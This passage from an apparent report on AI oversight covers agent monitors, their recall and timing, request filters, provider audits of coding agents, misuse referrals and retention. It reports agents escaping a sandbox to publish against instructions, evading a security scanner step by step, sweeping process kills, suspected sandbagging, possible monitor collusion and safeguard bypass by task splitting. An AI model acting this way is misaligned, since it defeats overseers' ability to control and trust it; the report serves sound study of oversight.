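About 95% of the flags were correct for all three. If half the scenarios were harmful, this corresponds to false positive rates of roughly 2% to 4%, so the wider view did not simply produce more alarms. However, Magnet needs experts to list the components in advance, so it would miss an attack that nobody had described.

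Giving a model the entire log may not work. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested one reader that judged sessions separately and another that received every incoming message in order. Both lost about half their recall when the harmful pattern was visible only across sessions, even though the log was well within what the model could read at once. Recall held up for a third reader, which kept only the 50 most relevant fragments. The test is small, with 54 scenarios in each set and models from one company, so it suggests only that storing more gives a reviewer more to find, but the review still needs a way to select what matters.

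None of these experiments measured how much privacy users lose when a monitor sees more of the record. A provider that judges sessions separately could delete each one afterwards, but Magnet requires it to keep a growing list of capabilities for each user's account. The researchers could have counted how many harmless users acquired such a list or had messages kept for comparison, but they reported only accuracy and compute use. Most of the other test records are synthetic and contain nobody's personal information, so they can't show what a human reviewer would learn about real people.

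Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". In one test, they created conversations in which the agent refused at the first step that would have required it to do something harmful. On most models, monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. If a provider sent every flagged conversation to human reviewers, they would read many in which the agent had already prevented the harm.

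### Early, late and missed alarms

When recall is calculated, alarms are usually counted no matter when in the run they came, even after the damage was done. Pramod and colleagues therefore added a measure that counts only alarms raised after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the attacker's goal was completed. In one example, this period began when the agent committed to sending a phishing email and ended when it mailed the stolen passwords to the attacker.

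By this measure, the monitor that caught 94% of the split tasks caught only 43% at the right time. Almost all of its other alarms came too early. An early alarm isn't always a failure, since most of those the researchers inspected concerned preparatory steps, and a cautious provider might want to stop the task there. But the evidence at that stage is weaker, and a legitimate user doing similar preparation would be stopped too.

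In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors intervened while they could still prevent harm, by showing them 4,033 recorded runs one step at a time. Four leading commercial models did not intervene in time in 18% to 22% of the unsafe runs, and they interrupted 12% to 25% of the safe ones.

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, two monitors built to judge finished records, missed only 8% and 5% of the unsafe runs but interrupted 59% and 65% of the safe ones. A tool that works for reviewing finished records may therefore be a poor live monitor.

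The researchers' own monitor can also pause the agent and ask a question. Training rewarded it most for letting the run continue before any sign of risk, asking once a concern had appeared, and stopping the run when harm was imminent. The larger version missed 22% of the unsafe runs and interrupted 25% of the safe ones, performing about as well as the weakest of the four commercial models. Being able to ask is still valuable because a live monitor can resolve a doubt by checking with the user before anything happens, whereas someone reading the log later has to infer what the user wanted.

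These percentages count every harmful run equally, whether the agent leaked one address or emptied a bank account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophes. A monitor that misses 18% of unsafe runs might miss mostly trivial ones or mostly serious ones, and the percentage would be the same.

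Measuring delay in seconds is another approach. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, tested a monitor that watches numerical signals such as cost, response time and user feedback. It groups them into five scores and keeps a running average of each:

new average = 0.25 × latest score + 0.75 × old average

The monitor raises an alarm if a score moves too far from its average, or if the combination of all five scores is unusual. Because the average follows the data, the monitor adapts to ordinary changes in workload, but it could also miss a drift slow enough to move the average with it.

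Shukla planted four kinds of fault in simulated workflows and ran each experiment ten times. When an agent drifted from its goal, the adaptive monitor detected this in 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits, and the false positive rate fell from 4.5% to 0.9%. The false positive rate rose to 7.5% when the monitor was set to catch 95% of all the faults. The paper also says the adaptive monitor was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster across all types of fault, which is inconsistent with the 6.7-second gain for goal drift.

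The study also used two weeks of logs from a real office assistant, with 8,400 events in which two people had marked the anomalies. These logs could have shown whether the method works on faults that nobody planted, but the main results don't separate them from the simulations. The delays are therefore best read as evidence that adaptive limits can beat fixed ones in a simulation, and are weak evidence of how long a real fault would go unnoticed.

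### Filters on user requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check what users ask a model and what it answers. They are trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, found that including examples of permitted topics improved resistance to attacks by more than 40%, probably because they make the boundary between permitted and forbidden topics clearer.

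The first version, now mainly of historical interest, used one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the reply. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that collects the published figures, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing required by 23.7%.

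The successor judges each reply together with its prompt, which gives the classifier more context. To limit the computing power needed, a very lightweight check first reads signals from inside Claude as it works and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that this combination could resist attacks better than a small separate classifier while using a hundredth of the computing power. The researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. The two checks complement each other because their errors are more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

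According to *Exstill*, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. At that rate, a service that receives ten million harmless queries a day would refuse 5,000 of them. The earlier figure of 0.38 percentage points measured the rise in all refusals, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but the disruption to ordinary users appears to have fallen sharply.

The refusal rate is stronger evidence than most benchmark figures because it comes from real users. Recall, the share of harmful requests that the filter stops, is harder to measure with real users. A provider can sample refused queries and check how many were harmless, but to measure recall it would also have to find the harmful requests that got through.

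## What developers have found by monitoring agents in use

Companies that monitor agents in real use can count the alarms, but they can't easily count the harmful cases their monitors miss. Providers that filter users' requests have the same problem. Monitoring real use is still informative, because agents have done things on ordinary jobs that no one had tested for.

### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

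In March 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described how it monitors the coding agents that its own employees use. The system is a retrospective audit, though a quick one. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes how it works:

1. When a session ends, its log goes to a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, at the time OpenAI's most powerful model.
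2. The monitor reads everything in the log, including the employee's messages, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
3. Within 30 minutes of the end of the session, the monitor assigns any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level.
4. Safety and security staff receive an alert, read the flagged session and investigate.

The monitor covered more than 99.9% of this traffic, and the rest came mainly from local or custom-built setups. In 20 million sessions, a gap of 0.1% would leave 20,000 unchecked, and the local or custom-built setups among them may also have unusual permissions.

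Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as scheming, where an agent coherently pursues a hidden aim. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or about seven a day and fewer than one session in 10,000. Many of these alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. OpenAI argues that the low rate limits the intrusion because people see only the sessions that look problematic, although the software reads almost all sessions in full.

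The monitor mostly found agents trying to get around restrictions to do what the user had asked, especially when the wording of the request encouraged it. In one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the block before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

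The monitor could not stop anything during a session. If an agent did something harmful at the start of a three-hour session, staff might not learn of it for three and a half hours. OpenAI acknowledged that a shorter delay would make the system more useful for security, and said it might eventually check actions before they ran.

### How much the monitor missed

According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. Critics replied that this is a weak test of recall. Employees tend to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which a monitor is also likely to catch, so their reports provide little evidence about its recall on subtle cases. A random sample would be more informative. If the monitor had flagged all 30 misbehaving sessions in such a sample, its recall would very probably be above 90%, because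 a monitor with 90% recall would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor had scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said this test was easier than real use in several ways.

Another worry was that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor copies of the same model. If the model were scheming, the copy reading the logs might deliberately not report it. A researcher who worked on the system agreed that the company needed to watch for such collusion, but argued that using the strongest models still made sense for now because the main problem seen so far was an excessive focus on completing tasks. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, check each trajectory.

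That is a reasonable answer to overeagerness, and an older model is less likely to share the newest one's faults. It is a less convincing answer to scheming, because much of the evidence that the agents were not scheming came from the monitors. In September 2026 the AI news publication Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked. This is one researcher's suspicion, but if it is right, the model might also underperform when monitoring other models, since that is a safety task.

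### The pause that OpenAI reported in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. It had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

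In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition. It was told to post the result only on OpenAI's internal chat, but the competition's rules called for entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published the result.

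OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. No review after publication could have taken the information back, but a live monitor would have had plenty of time in the hour before publication to notice what the model was trying to do.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A security scanner blocked the model, which then found a way past the scanner using steps that each looked acceptable on their own. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the scanner. A check that judged each action separately could miss the attempt, but a monitor that read the whole session would have seen these statements.

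Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done, and added a monitor. The monitor reads the entire trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. It then alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

The new monitor has the broad view of a log review and can also intervene, but the person who decides whether to continue wants the task finished. Claude Code's users approve nearly all requests for single steps but reject plans much more often, so people may also take an occasional warning about a whole session more seriously than frequent small requests.

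OpenAI tested the safeguards by rerunning the model in reconstructions of a small number of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. It did not publish the numbers. It cautioned that the model might not repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because the reconstructions were imperfect. The test also covered only failures OpenAI already knew about, so it doesn't measure how well the monitor would detect new kinds.

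The "low-severity" rating is debatable for some of the misses. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources, and failed. A severity rating based on the harm that actually resulted will understate the harm that the missed actions could have caused.

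Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing and for reporting the failures, but objected that catching more misbehavior does not remove the model's tendency to misbehave. He had hoped to hear that the model now rarely attempted such things, but OpenAI mostly reported that it caught more of the attempts. He thinks this approach can't work for long as models become better at avoiding detection. He also asked why the earlier system had caught the model only after the fact, and pointed out that people learned of these escapes largely because the model did not hide them, and might not have learned of others.

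His objection is strongest if developers respond to each failure only by patching the monitor. OpenAI also retrained the model, and it says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. But that claim relies on the same monitoring, and its recall is unknown.

### From reviewing sessions to stopping them

OpenAI extended its monitoring again in August, after agents in one of its security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Until then, the monitoring had focused on employees' use of OpenAI's most advanced models and on its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new system with several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces.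 They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

The system is meant to alert people within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alarms, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

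The process can take about an hour, which is too slow to stop the alleged deletion of 48,000 files in 103 seconds, but it could interrupt a model that spends many hours looking for a way out of its sandbox. Because an unresolved doubt leads to a pause, the burden of proof is on those who want to continue.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Anthropic's live classifiers for user requests use roughly 1%, but OpenAI's system does more, including investigating long trajectories.

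In September OpenAI began monitoring its customers' agents in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API simply stops. The monitoring covers all outside use of Astra with tools, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

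OpenAI warned customers that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. The new system affects more people's privacy than the March system, which read the work of OpenAI's own staff, because it also processes customers' sessions and any information about other people that their agents have opened.

### Fewer alarms and less readable reasoning

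Mowshowitz wanted evidence of a model that rarely tries to misbehave, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides some. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its employees and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the final part in a simulated workspace. A monitor then rated the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 means the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

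| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks flagged at level 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra may have misbehaved about half as often, or the monitor may have recognised less of its misbehaviour. Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain the drop, because level 3 flags still fell by about 57% after OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, which might explain some of the drop.

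Astra can also control its written reasoning much better than Sol can. OpenAI gave models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

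Monitors are harder to fool when they see an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in a test environment and conceal it. Monitors that could see Astra's actions caught far more of the sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning, and a highly sensitive monitor with the full trajectory caught almost all of it. But the system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority that pages the security team. If a correct flag waits in a queue, people review the action only after the fact, even though the monitoring is live.

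Privacy also depends heavily on which flags people read. At Astra's rates, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags at level 3 but 136,000 at levels 1 and 2. Many of the lower-level flags concern problems such as overstated confidence, which software could count without showing anyone the session.

### What developers do when they oversee agents themselves

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning, though they sometimes noticed that a run was taking unusually long. Some who tried to correct an agent midway found that this didn't work reliably, and one reported having to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

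The developers put more effort into oversight before and after the run than during it. They restricted what the agent could do, agreed a plan with it and divided large jobs into small ones. They discussed reviewing the finished work more than any other form of oversight, but they did not always review it closely. One approved every line, while others skimmed the changes, relied on test results or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. Each time they asked for a correction, they had to review the code again, because the agent might have changed something else.

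Unlike in OpenAI's audit, the developers in this kind of review mostly examined the product rather than the log. If an agent used a password without permission and then delivered working code, they could easily approve the code without learning how the agent had produced it.

The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study also relies on what participants said they did. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers seldom watched live because their tasks were short enough to check at the end. Agents now work for much longer, so live oversight is more important, but a person is less likely to sit and watch.

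### Checks before execution in coding tools

Coding tools increasingly use a second model for the live check. Besides Claude Code's auto mode, the main example is Auto-review in Codex, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). Codex works in a sandbox and must ask permission to act outside it. A separate agent now answers those requests instead of the user.

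In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the agent would have interrupted the user 720 times.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
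|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the check | File reads, searches and edits inside the project | Actions inside the sandbox |
| Ordinary actions refused | 0.4% | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real ones | 90.3% of synthetic ones |
| After a refusal | The agent looks for a safer way; three refusals in a row or 20 in total bring in the user | The agent looks for a safer way; repeated refusals stop it |

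The companies evaluated their tools on different actions, so the two columns don't show which tool is better. The refusal rates also include some correct refusals, because OpenAI measured Auto-review against requests that users had approved, and users approve some things they shouldn't.

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In tests, showing the classifier the agent's own messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic therefore considers the classifier complementary to a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. The classifier can catch a harmful action even when the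 agent conceals its motive, and the reasoning monitor can catch a harmful motive behind actions that look innocent.

Auto-review has a different gap because it does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled it into approving some commands, and that it does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

Without these checks, agents' actions would often go unchecked. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and that 62% of users have switched them off at some point or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had approved in advance any command that runs Python, a programming language that can do almost anything on a computer.

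Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that adding a person to the classifier would help little. Of the 143 dangerous commands that the testers blocked, the classifier had missed only six. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14% of all dangerous commands, so the two tended to miss the same ones. A careful owner of the code might do better than the testers, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

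Blocking an action can be valuable. At Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 computing units and deleting hundreds of processors' worth of unfinished training work. The number of blocks is less informative because it can include false alarms. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a refusal, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure, since with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of a wrongful refusal.

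Anthropic also used a retrospective audit to evaluate the live check. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference supports the experiment's findings, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The sample also excludes harmful sessions that the safety system did not flag.

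## How AI companies detect and act on misuse by users

Companies that offer AI to the public also have to look for people who want its help with fraud, hacking or violence. Because misuse often goes unreported, these companies rely mainly on software that scans conversations and on whatever records they have kept.

### From a first message to the police

Suppose a man spends three weeks asking ChatGPT about a former manager. He first asks for help with a complaint about her, later how to find out where she parks, and finally how long police usually take to reach that part of town. The table shows how his chats would move through OpenAI's system, based mainly on OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

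| Step | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Software scans messages and account behaviour for signs of misuse | Live, with further scans later |
| Reply | ChatGPT refuses, or answers without operational details | Live |
| Ended chat | ChatGPT closes a conversation that shows a fixation on violence | Live (announced in October 2026) |
| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged exchange and its context | Later |
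| More guarded replies | ChatGPT shares less with a user whose recent chats show warning signs | Live, but based on earlier chats |
| Ban | OpenAI closes the account and the user's other accounts | Later |
| Referral | OpenAI assesses the danger in more depth and may notify police | Later |

The man's first two requests would probably pass the live checks, because many people have an innocent reason to make them. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several conversations.

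Once software flags a user, a reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's past behaviour. This context helps protect people whose messages only sound alarming, but it also means that a stranger can read weeks of someone's chats because of one flag. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules.

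If the reviewer finds a serious violation, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately after that decision. Before then, the flag has to wait for someone to read it, and this wait may be the longer part of the detection delay.

A flag can also change the live checks. OpenAI trained its Astra model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) from users flagged as potentially high risk. This is less drastic than a ban for a user who was wrongly flagged, but users may never find out why the answers have become less helpful.

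Banned users can appeal, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may" tell users the reasons for a penalty and "may" reassess it.

OpenAI notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It doesn't require the user to have named a target, a weapon and a time. That rule makes sense for the man in the example, who has mentioned no weapon, but it leaves more to the judgment of the people reading his chats.

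### Police referrals and ended chats

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which quotes the post, notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how many users they were drawn from.

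Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count. OpenAI would have published the same number whether 180 of 200 referrals concerned people who were really dangerous or only 20 did, although the error rate would be 10% in the first case and 90% in the second. The count is even less useful for estimating recall, which depends on the dangerous users whom OpenAI did not refer. Outcomes would help, but they can be ambiguous. When police visit someone who then does nothing, it is often impossible to know whether they prevented an attack.

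OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that its referrals help. In one, which Rijo summarises, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer. They accuse him of having used ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his son, who is eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

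If those 54 days were consecutive, police arrested him around 20 June, before the third quarter began, so his case probably isn't one of the 200. It still suggests that a referral can lead to action. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If true, this is a serious gap, because the replies could show whether he was describing a plan, answering a question or continuing a story.

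OpenAI may now send police more information on its own initiative than governments ask it for. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the contents of users' data between January and June 2026, 28 emergency requests, and 620 requests for other data, such as account details. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make more than 400 referrals in half a year, over twice the content and emergency requests combined. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one request may cover several accounts. Referrals matter for privacy because OpenAI's own staff decide whether to make them, whereas a judge may review a government's demand.

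The same page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, which are separate from the police referrals. US law requires providers to report such material when they find it.

In the October post, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence or seriously harming someone. OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Ending a chat is a form of interception that doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. It may also cut off someone who is writing a crime novel or who is frightened by violent thoughts and wants help. A user who does intend harm can start again with another company's model, where nobody has seen the earlier messages.

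OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing how many chats it ends or accounts it bans. The most useful figures for judging the system would be how many flagged conversations staff read for each referral, how long each flag waited, and how often police considered the referral justified.

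### How long providers keep conversations

Reviewers can use a user's earlier conversations as context only if the provider still has them. The table compares the retention terms for consumer products, using OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini* and an earlier help page from Google (2025).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini apps |
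|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default |
| Flagged or reviewed chats | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years if flagged, and up to 7 years for the classifier's scores | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen them |

Someone planning a crime can shorten the record by deleting each chat as soon as it ends. If no classifier flagged the chats at the time, an investigator at OpenAI or Anthropic who became suspicious after two months could find at most about half of them. People with nothing to hide are less likely to delete their chats, so the companies may keep them for years. Long retention periods therefore reduce ordinary users' privacy more than a careful criminal's.

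Anthropic's two-year retention period for flagged chats avoids part of this problem, because a user can't erase evidence that the software has already flagged. It doesn't help with a new kind of fraud that the software didn't flag. Anthropic can also keep the scores for five years after the text is deleted, when nobody can check them against the original chats.

When users turn off activity saving, Google keeps their new conversations for 72 hours, according to its 2025 help page and the legal information site Terms.Law. During that time, it still uses the chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers (Google, 2026). An investigator who hears of a crime a week later would normally find nothing. Google keeps human-reviewed chats longer but disconnects them from the user's account, so they are better for studying a type of misuse than for finding the person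 responsible.

Business customers have different retention terms. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API, which companies use to build its models into their own software, for up to 30 days unless the law or a safety need requires longer. Owners of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces can set a retention period of 90 days or more. Anthropic, however, applies the same two-year and seven-year limits to flagged conversations on its business products as it does for consumers. In 2024, Google still kept logs for 72 hours under its "no-logging" option for businesses.

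Under zero data retention, live classifiers can still block a request, but OpenAI's staff can't later read what came before it. The customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow the rules. However, if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check.

### Stricter terms for the strongest models

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. The company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and replies on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic made the change because, according to its *Covered Models*, some misuse can be detected only across many requests.

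Many business customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule led companies including Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models, and that banks, hospitals and law firms said they couldn't let an outside company store their records. Anthropic discussed the problem with more than 100 customers and partly relented in September. The rule is still the default, but eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal work, while live classifiers still check their traffic.

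Anthropic plans to replace this exemption with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps monitoring records in cloud storage the customer controls. The customer can also decide who reviews flagged activity.

OpenAI has built something similar. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which works roughly as follows:

1. The customer keeps its prompts and replies in its own storage, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds.
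2. OpenAI's software examines related conversations together to look for patterns.
3. If it finds a risk, OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity, but not the text.
4. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the text if it wants to appeal or help an investigation.

This keeps much of the benefit of log review while preventing the provider's employees from reading the logs. How well it works probably depends on who is misusing the model. Anthropic told customers that in some cases it had seen, attackers had stolen a business customer's login details. A company in that position has good reason to share its records, but a company that is itself running a fraud controls the evidence against it and may share only the parts that look innocent.

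The provider's staff must also decide on a penalty without seeing what the customer did. An honest customer can correct a false alarm by sharing the text, but then gives up the confidentiality it was paying for.

After written notice, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model. Under one arrangement, OpenAI then stores the content in encrypted form, and no person reads it unless the law requires it. Under another, called Safety Retention, staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for investigating or preventing severe risks. Targeting a suspected customer is closer to the European courts' approach than Anthropic's default of keeping everyone's data is, but it can preserve only what the customer does after OpenAI has become suspicious.

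### What investigators found by combining records

The clearest example of why records are worth keeping is a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out most of the attack. They got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

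Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out the extent of the attackers' operation, closed their accounts as they found them and warned the affected organisations. The attackers had broken into a small number of their targets. The investigation came too late to keep those victims' data secret, but a warning could still help them remove the intruders and change their passwords. Closing the accounts may also have prevented break-ins at the other targets.

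A live check on a single task would have had little chance of revealing a campaign against 30 organisations. If Anthropic had stored no records, it might have blocked the first account it noticed, but it would have struggled to find the others or know whom to warn. Ten days is well within a 30-day retention period, so this case supports keeping records for weeks rather than years.

In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Record reported that the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for its impact, the highest rating it had given any campaign it disrupted. The Iranian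 operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, though their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

Much of the harm in both cases came before the bans. Closing a ChatGPT account doesn't withdraw a published article or make readers forget a false claim, and the operators can move to another model. Publicizing the operations may do more good than the bans, since editors can then retract the articles and readers can learn to distrust the source. But a live check would have been a weak alternative, because a request for an opinion piece looks much the same whether or not the user plans to sign it with a false name.

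One suspicious item can lead investigators to a larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank with copied academic work on its website and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people, so finding it early may have prevented more harm than the October bans did.

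Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes the other case, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, so the live safeguard worked. But the same user had also asked it to edit status reports that described a much wider set of covert operations against critics and foreign opponents. Editing a report is an ordinary request, and the refusal alone would not have revealed those operations.

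These are the cases that providers caught and chose to publish. They show that combined review can uncover operations that single checks miss, but they can't show how often it does or how many innocent users' chats investigators read in the process.

### Clio and learning from logs in bulk

Providers can also look for patterns without having a person read individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose:

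1. A language model summarises each conversation, including its topic, and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model gives each group a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. The system arranges the groups from broad to narrow, so that an analyst can start with "programming" and work down to a particular kind of task.

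Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, because a description of a very small group could identify someone. A model then checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that the system extracts only general patterns. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

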